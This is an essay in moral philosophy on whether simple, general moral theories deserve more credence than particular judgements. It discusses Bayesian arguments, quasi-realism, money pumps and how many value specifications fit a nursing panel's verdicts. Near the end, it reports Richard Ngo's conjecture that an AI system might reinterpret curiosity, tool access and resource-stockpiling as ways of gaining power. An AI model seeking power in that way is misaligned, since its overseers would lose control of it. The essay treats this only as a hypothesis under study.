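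Part of this discipline comes from the authority of courts, which has no exact counterpart in morality. A judge may have to follow a decision she thinks is mistaken, but a nurse who concludes that a colleague judged wrongly has no reason to copy him. A rule can also give clearer guidance than a series of sound decisions. After 1916, a manufacturer in New York could read Cardozo's rule and learn in advance to whom he owed care, which would have been much harder to work out from the earlier cases about a jar, a scaffold and a coffee urn.

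## Whether generality is evidence that a moral view is true

When Cardozo built his broad rule, he confined one awkward decision, about an exploded boiler, to its special facts. Moral philosophers often do something similar, though without a court's authority, when they give up a confident judgement because it conflicts with a simpler theory. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) describes a man who has promised to do something for A that will produce 1,000 units of good. The man finds that he could instead produce 1,001 units for B, to whom he has promised nothing. Ross thinks it clear that he should keep his promise. A philosopher who believes that the right act is always the one that does the most good has to disagree, and may think it worth accepting one odd verdict to have a single principle that covers every case.

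Whether a single general principle should override a particular judgement about a promise depends on how much reason there is to believe the principle. Its elegance is not an obvious reason. A better one would be that simple, general theories are more likely to be true than complicated ones. If so, when the principle and the judgement conflict, the judgement is probably mistaken.

### Judgements as data, principles as curves

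Scientists make a similar choice when they fit a theory to measurements. *Biting Bullets*, a post on the blog grecowansley, describes a hypothetical biologist who records 100 data points about sunlight, water, soil and plant growth. A model with 100 adjustable numbers can match every measurement, but it also matches the errors, so it predicts the growth of new plants badly. This is *overfitting*, and a model with fewer numbers can avoid it by missing some of the points. The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks that many philosophical theories overfit, but according to Greco's (2025) review of *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, his case studies come from metaphysics, epistemology and the philosophy of language.

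Hanson (2002), in *Why Health Is Not Special*, applied the comparison to ethics. The data are people's intuitions about what to do in particular cases, and the curves are sets of moral principles. Beckstead (2013), who credits Hanson with the idea, developed it in a doctoral thesis about the importance of the far future. He insists that intuitions really are a kind of data, not just analogous to data, and thinks people should adjust their confidence in moral theories as they would in any other hypothesis.

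Both use Bayes's rule, which combines two numbers for each theory. The *prior* is how probable the theory seemed before the data came in. The *likelihood* is how probable those data would be if the theory were true. To compare a theory with a single principle (*S*) and a theory with many separate duties (*M*) in the light of judgements *J*, we multiply the ratio of the priors by the ratio of the likelihoods:

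$$\frac{P(S\mid J)}{P(M\mid J)}=\frac{P(S)}{P(M)}\times\frac{P(J\mid S)}{P(J\mid M)}$$

Beckstead's main lesson is that the more error people expect in their data, the more they should rely on their priors. If God dictated the measurements, a scientist could reject any theory that conflicted with one of them. If her instrument reads "6" whatever happens, she can rely only on her prior beliefs. The reliability of moral intuitions presumably lies somewhere between these extremes.

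So a counterexample can be convincing on its own and still do little damage to a theory. Suppose an intuition comes from a process that is right 60 per cent of the time. If that were all the evidence, we should give a theory that contradicts it at most 40 per cent credence. But if the theory fits many other intuitions and no rival does as well, the conflicting intuition becomes less credible. Beckstead does think some counterexamples are fatal. Average utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the highest average well-being, implies that a hell full of tormented people gets better if we add many more people whose torment is slightly milder. People drawn to the theory were mostly thinking about good lives, so they had not considered such cases, and hardly anyone doubts that extra lives of torment make things worse.

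Beckstead uses an example from mathematics to answer the objection that ethics, unlike biology, doesn't rest on observation. Someone who can't prove that every differentiable function is continuous can still test one function after another. How confident she should become depends on how plausible the generalisation was to begin with and how error-prone her tests are, not on observation of the world. This seems a good answer, although a proof may eventually show which of her tests were wrong, and there is no agreed way of checking moral intuitions like that.

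### Ten judgements and one principle

None of this explains why a simple theory should be more probable than a complicated one. Michael Zhao offers an explanation in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* (2024), but he thinks only moral realists can use it. He counts people who think that moral truths depend on human minds as realists.

Zhao asks what could justify "radical moral theorizing", the search for a theory that is consistent, simple and deep even where it conflicts with many existing judgements. A simple theory has few principles and few basic moral concepts. A deep theory has principles far enough removed from particular cases to help us understand the verdicts on them. A realist can easily defend consistency, because reality contains no contradictions, so an inconsistent theory can't be true.

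In discussing simplicity and depth, Zhao adapts an argument about science that Elliott Sober developed from the work of Hans Reichenbach. Suppose two students hand in identical essays. The essays would very probably match if the students had worked together, and almost certainly would not if they had worked alone. So we should conclude that they worked together, unless we had very strong grounds beforehand for thinking otherwise. This explanation is simpler, because it involves one cause instead of two, but we accept it because it makes the evidence more probable.

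Zhao's moral version of the argument starts from facts such as that injuring people, breaking promises and failing to return kindness are all wrong. A pluralist like Ross explains these facts by separate duties that have nothing deeper in common. The rival explanation is that one feature, perhaps causing suffering, makes all these acts wrong. If there are *n* separate duties that may or may not hold, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of moral facts, only one of which is actual. If a single feature determines which acts are wrong and there are *m* candidates for it, there are only *m* possible sets.

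Take ten kinds of act, all of them in fact wrong, and twenty candidate features, only one of which would make all ten wrong. If every possibility is equally likely, the probability of the actual facts is 1 in 1,024 under pluralism and 1 in 20 under a single principle:

$$\frac{P(J\mid S)}{P(J\mid M)}=\frac{1/20}{1/2^{10}}=\frac{1{,}024}{20}\approx 51$$

The facts are about 51 times as likely if the single principle is true as they are if pluralism is true. Someone who began by thinking pluralism ten times as likely as the single principle should now think the single principle about five times as likely as pluralism.

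Zhao accepts that people have only fallible judgements about these facts and that simple theories usually conflict with some of them. Suppose, then, that each judgement is 90 per cent reliable and that errors are independent, so that a mistake about promises makes a mistake about gratitude no more likely. Count only the feature that fits best, and let *k* be the number of judgements that conflict with it. The ratio becomes:

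$$\frac{\frac{1}{20}\times 0.9^{\,10-k}\times 0.1^{\,k}}{1/2^{10}}$$

If an act is as likely to be wrong as not, people are as likely to judge it wrong as not wrong, however reliable they are.

| Judgements in conflict with the single principle | Odds on this evidence |
|---|---|
| None | About 18 to 1 for the single principle |
| One | About 2 to 1 for the single principle |
| Two | About 4.5 to 1 against it |
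| Three | About 41 to 1 against it |

Each conflict with a verdict divides the odds in favour of the single principle by nine. If suffering explains nine of the verdicts but not the wrongness of breaking a promise to someone who will never find out, the odds still slightly favour the single principle. If it also fails to explain why ingratitude is wrong when nobody notices, the odds favour pluralism. This count slightly underrates the single principle, because other features that fit the verdicts fairly well should also add to its total. A second feature with only two conflicts would reduce the odds against the single principle from 4.5 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1. Even so, simplicity makes up for very few exceptions here, and theories such as utilitarianism conflict with common judgements about promises, gratitude, desert and much else.

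### Whether duties fall like coins

Most of the 51 to 1 advantage comes from treating each duty, under pluralism, as if a coin toss decided whether it holds. Ross would reject this because he denies that his basic duties are arbitrary. Each rests on a definite circumstance, such as having made a promise or received a kindness, which he thinks nobody could seriously regard as morally insignificant.

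If Ross is right, a pluralist should have expected injury and promise-breaking to be wrong. Even a modest expectation cancels the single principle's advantage. If a pluralist gives each of the ten verdicts a probability of 74 per cent, their joint probability is about 1 in 20, the same as under the single principle. At 90 per cent each, the evidence favours pluralism by about 7 to 1, even though the single principle fits the verdicts perfectly.

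Zhao could reply that this uses the evidence twice. His count concerns what a pluralist should expect before knowing any specific moral facts, and Ross's confidence that promises matter seems to be knowledge of that kind. Also, anyone who expected injury to be wrong would probably have expected suffering to matter more than most of the other nineteen features, so the figure of 1 in 20 should rise too. These are fair points, but they don't give us a principled way to choose the numbers. We know how unlikely it is that two students will independently write the same essay because we know a lot about students and essays. We have no comparable evidence about how often promise-breaking is permissible across a range of moralities.

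The ten verdicts may not be independent under pluralism either. Ross lists seven basic duties: fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others. He derives the duty not to lie from fidelity, because people who enter a conversation implicitly promise to tell the truth. If his seven duties covered all ten kinds of act, there would be 128 possible sets of facts instead of 1,024, and the advantage of the single principle would fall to about 6 to 1.

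The number of candidate features also matters. Twenty is a short list, but a philosopher who may invent features can always define one that belongs to exactly the acts he wants, as the nurse did with her grandmother's bees. Acts can be selected from ten kinds in 1,024 ways, so if 1,024 invented features are all equally serious candidates, the advantage disappears. Zhao's argument therefore works only for features that people had reason to take seriously before they checked which verdicts the features fit. It supports a principle about suffering much better than one about "suffering, or else broken promises on weekdays".

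### When judgements go wrong together

The figures in the table also assume that people's errors are independent. Beckstead explains why this matters with two compasses. One wavers at random around north, so anyone who watches it long enough can work out where north is. The other has been reset to waver around whatever direction the first happened to show at one moment. Watching it longer gives a better idea of where it tends to point, but not of where north is.

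Beckstead thinks that moral intuitions are often like the second compass. Philosophers who reject a theory may point out that it fails in dozens of variations on a case, but if one bias affects all the variations, the later ones add almost no evidence. In the example with two conflicts, suppose the judgements about promises and gratitude always go wrong together, perhaps because both come from the same exaggerated respect for the past. They then count as a single conflict, and the odds move from 4.5 to 1 against the single principle to about 2.2 to 1 in its favour.

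Beckstead cites evidence that people's moral judgements share errors. In one experiment, participants compared two programmes that would each save 4,500 refugees from cholera. They preferred the one in a camp of 11,000 people to the one in a camp of 250,000, apparently because it would save a larger share of the camp. In another, the order in which philosophers read a set of moral cases affected their verdicts, as it does other people's. He also cites the long history of confident and mistaken opinions about slaves, women and foreigners, in which the same error distorted judgements about very many cases.

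Shared errors can also weaken the case for the single principle. People may agree that ten kinds of act are wrong because they all feel sympathy for those who suffer, and sympathy would lead them to judge this way whether or not suffering is what makes acts wrong. The ten judgements would then fit a principle about suffering very well without being ten independent pieces of evidence for it. So we cannot tell which side correlated errors favour unless we know which judgements share a source.

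Hanson suggests two signs that an intuition is suspect. One is an unusually accidental origin, as when an intuition arises only in very special circumstances. The other is a hidden bias towards oneself or one's own group, as in a slaveholder's sincere belief that slaves could not cope with freedom. These signs may help find errors, but neither has much to do with generality. The slaveholder's belief covers a great many people and draws very few distinctions among them, whereas Ross's verdict about the promise to A concerns a single act and doesn't obviously serve anyone's interests.

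### Whether ethics should be expected to be simple

Ross thinks it is more important for a theory to fit the facts than to be simple, and he warns against "a hastily reached simplicity". He would welcome a single logical basis for all the duties if further reflection uncovered one, but he sees no reason to expect it. A man may have a duty in one case because he made a promise and in another because he wronged someone. If neither reason turns out on reflection to reduce to the other, Ross thinks nobody should assume in advance that it must.

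Ross also treats moral convictions as data, but his rule for rejecting them is stricter than Beckstead's. A scientist rejects a perception as an illusion because it conflicts with more accurate perceptions. Ross thinks people should likewise give up a moral conviction only when it conflicts with other convictions that stand up better to reflection, so a theory's simplicity would not be enough reason to give one up.

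Ross doesn't extend this protection equally to every judgement. He thinks people can *know* that a promise creates a claim on them, but that a verdict about what to do in a particular case, where claims compete, is never more than probable opinion. People learn the general principle from particular cases, much as children learn from matches and balls that two and two make four. So he trusts generalisations such as "promises bind" more than final verdicts on single acts, but he objects to reducing all these generalisations to one.

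Zhao uses these differences to explain why some realists build bold theories and others don't. The two groups disagree about how simple the moral truth is likely to be. Moral naturalists, who think moral facts are part of the natural world, tend to expect simple explanations because they think nature usually has them. Non-naturalists think morality is entirely separate from the natural world, so they have no such reason to expect simplicity, and many are particularists. Zhao's explanation fits the general pattern, but a naturalist need not expect ethics to be simple. Health, for example, is presumably part of the natural world, yet no single feature makes every healthy body healthy.

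Realists also disagree about how far to trust existing judgements. Ross and his fellow intuitionist H. A. Prichard trusted many of them completely, and produced an orderly version of common-sense morality. Michael Huemer, a more recent realist, thinks intuitions may often result from parochial bias or from the way someone describes a case, and is much more willing to revise them. Zhao concludes roughly that a realist should pursue radical theorizing if and only if he expects the moral truth to be simple or lacks high confidence in ordinary judgements.

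The last part of this is too quick, because distrust of intuitions also weakens the evidence for a theory that fits them. If each judgement in the worked example is only 70 per cent reliable, a conflict divides the theory's odds by a little over two instead of nine, but a perfect fit then favours the theory by only about 1.4 to 1, compared with 18 to 1 before. People who distrust their intuitions fall back on their priors, as Beckstead said they should, and will end up with a simple theory only if they already favoured simplicity.

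Hanson assumes that priors usually favour simpler curves, so he thinks people who expect more error should prefer simpler principles. He says this might lead them to something as simple as utilitarianism, but need not. Beckstead expects doubts about intuition to lead people towards simple theories only if they already count simplicity in a theory's favour. He notes that the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Larry Temkin do not, and he leaves the dispute open.

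### Why quasi-realists cannot easily borrow the argument

Zhao's reasoning works only if there are moral facts for theories to match. *Non-cognitivists* deny that there are. They think that someone who calls an act wrong is expressing an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing a fact. *Quasi-realists*, such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard, are non-cognitivists who think they can still talk about moral truth. On their view, saying "it is true that lying is wrong" is just saying that lying is wrong.

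A quasi-realist might restate the argument without mentioning facts. He could say it is more probable that injury is wrong, promise-breaking is wrong, and so on, given a single principle than given many separate duties. His degrees of belief in moral claims would then only need to obey the ordinary rules of probability. Zhao sees three obstacles to this restatement.

It isn't clear that attitudes come with degrees of belief. Michael Smith pointed out that disapproval varies only in strength, and that its strength already reflects how wrong people think something is, not how sure they are. People who disapprove of murder more strongly than theft think that murder is worse. Nicholas Makins has proposed that people are confident to the extent that their attitudes are unmixed, so someone who is half inclined to approve of a lie is less sure that it is wrong. But the argument also requires *conditional*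 degrees of belief, such as how confident someone is that ingratitude is wrong on the supposition that only suffering matters. Zhao doubts that an account like Makins's can supply these.

Even if it can, the quasi-realist still has to explain why such attitudes should change according to Bayes's rule. The rule makes sense for beliefs about whether two students collaborated, because there is a fact about whether they did. It is much less clear why someone with mixed feelings about lying should adjust those feelings by exactly the amount the rule requires.

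Zhao admits that quasi-realists may overcome these obstacles, and they have already made sense of a lot of moral talk that once seemed to belong only to realists. They have to explain moral confidence somehow, since people often say they are fairly sure something is wrong. But until they can also explain why this confidence should obey the rules of probability, they can't use Zhao's reason for giving up a judgement in favour of a simpler theory. They would need another reason to want a simpler theory, and Zhao argues that the practical, moral and personal reasons open to anti-realists all fail.

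## Generality as a value held within one moral view

An anti-realist who wants a simpler moral theory might refuse to look for a further reason to want one. He could say that he cares about generality much as other people care about loyalty or mercy. On this view, reason doesn't oblige anyone to extend a judgement beyond the case at hand, and a principle's breadth is no evidence that it is true. Generality is a value in some moral outlooks but not others, and a person who doesn't care about it has made no mistake.

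People who value generality may want different things from it. Some want impartiality, so that nobody has special standing, and some want fairness, so that people in similar situations are treated similarly. Others want order, meaning a coherent set of values that they can grasp as a whole. A set of values can have some of these qualities and lack others. A code with ten exceptions may be perfectly impartial but not very orderly. Someone whose only principle is to enrich himself has very orderly values, though they give him special standing.

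### Two rules for the nurse

The panel of nurses judged only cases in which the patient was a stranger. Two rules agree with all eight of its verdicts:

- **The short rule.** A nurse may disclose a secret if someone else is in danger, the patient agrees, or the law requires it.
- **The family rule.** The same conditions apply, except that danger alone does not permit a nurse to disclose a relative's secret.

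Both rules are universal, and they differ on only one of the sixteen kinds of case. In that kind of case, a relative has put someone in danger and has not agreed to disclosure, and the law does not cover disclosure. The nurse's brother, who has threatened a neighbour, is an example.

A utilitarian would prefer the short rule. The harm to the neighbour is just as bad whoever threatens it, so he thinks kinship is no more relevant than bed numbers. He would like an even shorter rule, because danger, agreement and the law matter to him only through their effects on well-being. He might still teach nurses the family rule if he thought families would otherwise avoid treatment, but he would regard it as a useful policy, not an account of what matters.

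Before ranking the rules, a pluralist like Ross would want to know whether being someone's sister creates a duty of its own. He would try to find out by thinking about brothers rather than by counting clauses. Someone who believes that family ties matter in themselves would prefer the family rule, because she would think the short rule leaves out something that the extra clause supplies.

The defender of family ties has nothing against general rules but wants this particular distinction, so his disagreement with the other two is about brothers rather than generality. To isolate generality, we can compare the short rule with a sixteen-row table that gives the same verdict as the rule in every case, so that every patient fares the same under both. The short rule is easier to teach and remember, but that is hardly a reason to change one's mind about a case. So a taste for generality has moral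 consequences only when it helps someone choose between rules that treat people differently, and they must then weigh it against whatever else they care about.

### Doing whatever seems right each time

In *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?*, the first of two linked essays, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why anyone who thinks there are no moral facts should bother to organise their moral judgements into general principles. He imagines a man who does whatever he wants, or whatever seems reasonable, in each case. This man follows no general principles, and his choices fit his intuitions at least as well as any principle could.

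One objection is that a slaveholder could have said the same. Carlsmith takes this seriously, but says anti-realists still have to explain what it means for the slaveholder's policy to be wrong, and why systematising would correct it. He doubts that the slaveholders' mistake was to hold values that took too long to describe.

An anti-realist can also reject the criticism that the man's values are overfitted. Scientists avoid overfitting because simpler models are usually a better guide to the truth, but an anti-realist thinks there is no moral truth to find. Nor does the man need a compact description to predict his own choices, since he can ask himself what he would do.

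He may still be stuck when he meets a new case and has no intuition about it. Carlsmith thinks this worry has some force, but not enough. People usually have some intuition, and the pressing question is whether it is correct. When they have none, they can wait until the case arises, and most philosophers' examples never will. Waiting is harder for a nurse than for a philosopher, because she may have an hour to decide about her brother, and her colleagues need to know what she will do.

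### Preferring a system

Perhaps some people just like their values to be systematic. Carlsmith quotes Nate Soares, who works on AI safety, as an example. Soares finds that he cares more about his close friends but disapproves of favouring people because of coincidences of time and place, and he wants to resolve such inconsistencies.

Carlsmith thinks that treating consistency as one preference among many gives it the wrong role. People should weigh a preference against their others, but moral philosophers treat consistency as a limit on what anyone can do. For example, someone who has decided both to buy a suit and not to buy it has described a policy that nobody could follow, so consistency isn't just one more consideration for him to weigh.

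Other structural requirements don't have this defence. Suppose that 100 people live wonderful lives, each with a welfare of 99 on some scale, and consider two changes:

1. Everyone's welfare rises to 100, and a million lizards come into existence in a distant place, each with a life barely worth living (a welfare of 1). The original people gain and nobody is harmed, so this seems an improvement.
2. Everyone, human or lizard, now gets a welfare of 2. The total rises from 1,010,000 to 2,000,200, the average nearly doubles, and everyone is equal. This seems an improvement too.

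"Better than" is *transitive* if, whenever X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, X is better than Z. If "better than" is transitive, the final world is better than the original. Philosophers call this sort of result the repugnant conclusion, and many people would rather reject it. Someone who accepts both changes but still prefers the original world has circular preferences.

A person can live with intransitive preferences among three worlds. He can follow them whenever he chooses between two of the worlds, and he needs another way to choose only when all three are available. If he also likes transitivity, he has to ask how much he likes it. Carlsmith doubts that a liking for structure would, or should, outweigh suffering, death or the loss of a wonderful world. Compared with these, structure seems to him "too dry and thin" to be what gives ethics its point.

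### Paying to go round in a circle

A more practical argument is that circular preferences cost money. The man in the example would pay a little to exchange the original world for the one with the lizards, a little more to make everyone equal, and more again to return to the original world. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. If coherent preferences would protect him, he seems to have a reason to systematise his preferences, whatever he thinks about moral facts.

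Carlsmith used to like this argument but now has doubts. The man can foresee the trap, pick the world he would choose from all three, and stick to his plan. Johan Gustafsson, who has written a book on money pumps, objects that keeping a commitment against one's later preferences is irrational, but Carlsmith doesn't accept this. Planning won't help if the man doesn't know what he will be offered. He might choose chocolate over vanilla, then pay to switch to vanilla when he learns that strawberry is also available. That seems silly, but such losses are probably rare and small, and he might gain more from practising public speaking than from avoiding them.

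To become coherent, the man must also give up one of the preferences in the circle, all of which he cares about. He can't decide which one from the fact that he would save a dollar, and he may care about each of them more than a dollar. Carlsmith adds that the argument assumes the man has settled goals and wants to achieve more of them, when he is asking what his goals should be.

The point about price seems to refute the claim that everyone must systematise to avoid loss. It doesn't refute the weaker argument that someone who finds he hardly cares about one link in the circle may as well drop it.

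### Convenience, fairness and taste

Zhao considers practical, moral and personal reasons that an anti-realist might give for radical theorising. He rejects all three kinds, but does not object to modest tidying.

The practical reason is that a simple theory might be easier to use. Common-sense morality contains many basic ideas, and people disagree about the meaning of some of them, such as fairness and harm. Yet Zhao observes that people usually reach everyday moral verdicts quickly and easily, whereas a utilitarian may have to calculate the consequences of many possible acts. He also finds it odd to defend killing one person to save five by saying that the theory behind it is convenient. And nobody has explained how much fit a person should give up for convenience. A realist can measure both fit and simplicity by their effect on the probability that a theory is true, but an anti-realist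 has no such common measure.

The best reply, made in a reader's comment on Carlsmith's first essay, is that societies need standards simple enough for people to use in making decisions and punishing violations. A nurse may judge effortlessly, but patients need to know whether she will keep a secret before they tell her one. This is a good reason to publish a fairly short code. It is a much weaker reason to accept utilitarianism, because nurses are unlikely to follow a code that departs far from what they already think.

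Zhao takes the moral reason from Shelly Kagan, who rejects *dangling distinctions*, his term for distinctions that people treat as morally relevant although no more general distinction explains why. A slaveholder might discover that skin colour accounts for his intuitions about when to help someone being whipped, but the discovery wouldn't justify those intuitions. Fairness could be the basis for Kagan's ban. If I blame Tom for breaking a promise, I should blame Jane equally for doing the same, unless I can justify treating some difference between them as relevant.

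Zhao replies that many dangling distinctions survive reflection, including those between friend and stranger and between drowning someone and letting him drown. Most people think the killer is worse, and they are surer of this than of the claim that every distinction needs a deeper one behind it. Kagan's own theory also has no deeper basis for its distinction between maximising the good and failing to maximise it. A critic who allows one brute distinction but insists on having as few as possible already values simplicity.

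Kagan's supporters could narrow the ban to distinctions that harm people who cannot be given a reason for them. This would still condemn the slaveholder, but it would allow most friendships, since strangers have friends of their own and can see why friendship matters. The narrower principle seems better, but it comes from a view about what people owe one another, and it does not support the idea that morality should have a single foundation.

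The remaining reason to value generality is personal taste. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett explained his pursuit of general principles by a wish "to be whole and interconnected in my person". Zhao accepts that nobody can criticise Bennett for this wish, but thinks it is a poor basis for judging other people. He borrows a principle from David Enoch, a moral realist. When a group is deciding what to do together and everyone else wants to go to the park, a person who wants to watch a film shouldn't insist on it. Similarly, Zhao argues, someone who is a utilitarian because of a taste for simplicity shouldn't condemn the majority for refusing to kill one person to save five.

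As it stands, this argument proves too much. If there are no moral facts, an attachment to ordinary judgements is also a preference, and an abolitionist in a slaveholding town would have to defer to his neighbours. Zhao could answer that a taste in theories is different from a horror of cruelty. The abolitionist can point to the suffering that whipping causes, but Bennett can't point to anything that should make other people want to be interconnected. That seems right. A person may reasonably let a taste for generality shape his own life, but it gives him little standing to blame people who don't share it.

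### Knowing what one's choices add up to

Carlsmith's second essay defends moral reflection as a way of taking responsibility for one's life. Taking responsibility requires people to understand what they are and what they could be, and then to choose. He returns to the man with circular preferences and questions him over four days. The man accepts one of the two changes on Monday and the other on Tuesday. On Wednesday he says he prefers the original world to the lizards, and on Thursday he says circular preferences are crazy. Each answer sounds sensible, but all four cannot be true of the same person. The man now has a false belief about himself, and he may use it to look down on people who have noticed the problem.

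General principles can also show that people have misdescribed themselves, as when a man who owns slaves helps to write a declaration that all men are equal. Carlsmith sees a milder version of the problem in friends who have given up utilitarianism for the view that ethics is "a big mess". He has some sympathy with them, but thinks they lose self-knowledge. Utilitarians at least know what they are fighting for, whereas people who rely on common sense may not know what their choices add up to or where their reactions came from.

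His main example of choosing is a man eating pork at dinner who hears about someone who keeps a dog in a crate too small for it to roll over in, and who plans to slit its throat and eat it. The man is horrified, but then he remembers that farmers treat pigs in much the same way, and finds that this hardly bothers him. He wonders whether he cares about soft fur, but imagining a hippo in a crate upsets him too. Eventually he finds a theory that fits. He responds to the suffering of animals that his culture treats as important, and his culture picked those animals for reasons to do with farming, zoos and cuteness.

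A realist would call this pattern biased and arbitrary. Carlsmith thinks anti-realists are too quick to use the same words, because everything people care about has some causal history. The man still has to decide whether to keep eating pork. Carlsmith suggests he look again at the dog and then the pig, and ask what he was recoiling from. If he gives up pork because pigs suffer, he cares about pigs even if he never feels much for them, since what people value depends partly on what they choose.

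This is more convincing than an appeal to tidiness, because the man changes his diet for the sake of pigs, and the search for a general pattern only helped him notice them. But he could look just as hard, understand exactly which pattern he follows, and carry on eating pork. Carlsmith warns people not to simplify themselves to become easier to see, and a nurse who holds the family rule may know herself perfectly well. Carlsmith also accepts that his account ultimately relies on some brute motivation, and that it leaves open how much self-examination is worth compared with, for example, going for a jog.

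### A habit from reasoning about facts

The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes the urge to simplify as one side of a trade-off. He calls the process *value systematisation*, in which an agent comes to treat its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. The agent balances simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, which means preserving the values it already has. One way to write this is as a cost that the agent tries to keep low:

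$$\text{Cost}(V)=\text{Complexity}(V)+\lambda\times\text{Change}(V_0,V)$$

Here *V₀* is the agent's present set of values, *V* is a possible replacement, and *λ* measures how much the agent minds changing. Someone with a high *λ* keeps nearly all his judgements, while someone with a low *λ* may become a utilitarian, which is Ngo's clearest example. A scientist can set a similar balance by finding out how error-prone her instruments are, but an anti-realist has no comparable way to choose *λ*.

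Ngo thinks that unsystematised values are poorly defined. For example, a nurse who values both keeping secrets and preventing harm has no procedure for deciding what to do when they conflict. She could, however, go with whichever seems weightier at the time, as most people do. Critics have also pointed out that a drive to simplify would itself have to be a value, and one strong enough to override the values it simplifies. Ngo agrees that the drive is uneven, since people rarely feel a need to systematise their taste in food.

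Ngo, whose own concern is AI, suggests that a system which had come to value curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might reinterpret them all as ways of gaining power. This is a conjecture about future systems, and he expects that early ones may be more conservative than people.

Wei Dai calls the same habit "moral simplification" and offers a possible explanation. When most of our intuitions about something fit a pattern, we tend to dismiss the rest as mistakes. For example, someone whose impressions of the sizes of shapes mostly match the mathematical idea of area has good reason to correct the few that don't. Dai suggests that people may have carried this preference for simplicity over from factual questions to values, where it may or may not make sense. He also mentions other explanations, including that moral philosophers compete for status with theories that are simple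 and fit many intuitions.

Even if Dai is right, an accidental origin doesn't discredit the preference, but it does mean that an anti-realist can't defend the preference by citing its success with facts. Dai also observes that adopting a theory tends to weaken the intuitions that conflict with it. Two people who start with the same intuitions might therefore end up with different theories because they encountered the theories in a different order, and each would later find that their own theory fits their intuitions well.

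### Who has to answer the charge

If generality is only a value that some people hold, a utilitarian who calls the family rule arbitrary has not yet given a nurse who thinks kinship is relevant any reason to change her mind. He would do better to appeal to something she already cares about, such as the neighbour's fear. The comparison with pigs could move the man at dinner because he already hated what was happening to the dog.

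Other people still don't have to leave her alone. The neighbour can object to being put in danger, and voters can change the law, whatever she thinks about kinship. Similarly, a slaveholder who dismisses the charge of arbitrariness gains no right to keep slaves by doing so. An anti-realist can oppose him on the slaves' behalf without first showing that his values are arbitrary.

People who summarise someone else's judgements need to be more careful. Suppose a hospital committee asks the nurse for her verdicts on eight cases involving strangers and then writes a code in her name. Whether it picks the short rule because it is shorter or picks the family rule instead, it makes a decision about her brother that she never made. To avoid adding a value of its own, the committee would have to ask her about relatives or leave the question open. It also needs to be careful about discarding a verdict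 because it doesn't fit a pattern, since she may have made a mistake or may have seen a difference that the committee missed.

### Whether the circle is vicious

Someone who loves generality will probably want a general rule for how much it should count, such as "always adopt the broadest principle available". He is then using his taste for generality to decide how much weight that taste should have. Someone who trusts particular judgements does something similar when she decides case by case how far to simplify. They could both agree to value whatever they would value after ideal reflection, but they would still have to decide how much simplifying that reflection should involve.

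This circle is vicious if either of them offers it as a proof, because it would persuade only people who already agree, but it is harmless as a description of what someone stands for. A brave man may be glad that he values courage, and nobody expects him to defend this without appealing to his own values.

His other values can also correct him. If only simplicity counted, the best set of values would be empty, so anyone who cares about anything already lets something other than generality limit how far he simplifies. He can find roughly where that limit lies by asking whether he would hand over his own brother to make his moral code simpler. If he wouldn't, he values generality less than his principle implied.

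### What consistency requires

Consistency is easier to defend, because nobody can both tell a secret and keep it. Carlsmith is right that this doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, but the impossibility applies to acts and policies, and people can still hold conflicting judgements. Zhao's example is Sartre's student, who may judge both that he should join the resistance and that he should not. People also tend to call a policy safe when told it has a 90 per cent chance of success, and risky when told it has a 10 per cent chance of failure.

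Allan Gibbard argued that an inconsistent morality fails its purpose because it doesn't give clear guidance on how to act. An anti-realist can accept this, since anyone who asks what to do wants an answer he can act on. Zhao's point that ordinary judgement is effortless has less force here, because the student still doesn't know whether to leave.

Consistency requires much less than generality does. Carlsmith discusses three claims that cannot all be true: it is wrong to let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit, it is permissible to buy such a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and there is no morally significant difference between the two cases. A person can become consistent by giving away the money, or by deciding that distance matters, which adds a distinction. Someone who does not generalise from his particular judgements has no inconsistency to fix,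 because he never claimed that the cases are alike.

Transitivity is harder to classify. Carlsmith imagines someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. One lottery ticket gives him an even chance of apples or pears, and another an even chance of oranges or grapes. He prefers apples to oranges and pears to grapes, so the first ticket seems better. But he also prefers grapes to apples and oranges to pears, so the second seems better too, and he can't choose each over the other.

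He contradicts himself only if he accepts that a ticket is better whenever each of its prizes beats an equally likely prize on the other ticket. He can reject this principle and take whichever ticket he likes. The more principles he rejects, the harder it is to catch him in a contradiction, but the less he can say about why he chose as he did.

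## Why the same judgements fit many value specifications

Consistency does not determine how to extend judgements to new cases. The short rule and the family rule are both consistent, and both fit all eight of the nursing panel's verdicts. They are two of the 256 value specifications that fit those verdicts.

### Counting the specifications that fit

A table with sixteen rows, each marked "permitted" or "forbidden", can represent any specification for the nurse's case. There are therefore 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible tables. Each new kind of case that the panel judges fixes one row and halves the number of tables that still fit. After *k* kinds, the number left is:

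$$2^{16-k}$$

Suppose the panel goes on to judge two kinds of case about relatives. It forbids disclosure when the patient is a relative and no other feature is present, and permits it when the law requires disclosure of a relative's secret. The panel has now judged ten kinds, and 64 tables agree with all its verdicts. Half of these tables permit the nurse to reveal her brother's threat, and half forbid it. They also split evenly on each of the other five unjudged kinds. Even if the panel judged every kind except the brother's, two tables would remain, one permitting disclosure and one forbidding it. Someone who began by thinking all the tables equally likely would learn nothing from any of these verdicts about whether the nurse may reveal the threat.

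So a learner's conclusion about the brother depends on preferences among the tables that it had before it saw the verdicts. These preferences can be hard to notice. The developer chose to use one weight per feature and a threshold, which rules out all but 1,882 of the 65,536 tables, and all but 20 of the 256 that fit the panel's verdicts about strangers. Such a specification could not, for example, permit disclosure about a relative who refuses and forbid it about one who agrees, because the panel's verdicts require a positive weight for agreement.

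Of those 20 tables, 14 forbid the nurse from revealing her brother's threat and 6 permit it. Yet the developer's procedure produces a specification that permits it, because the weight for kinship stays at its starting value of zero. If the developer had started that weight well below zero, the same training examples would have produced a specification that forbids disclosure. The verdict in the brother's case therefore depends on a starting value that the developer probably never thought of as a moral choice.

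### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that the obvious remedy, preferring the simplest specification that fits, is incomplete. This holds whether or not simplicity is evidence of moral truth.

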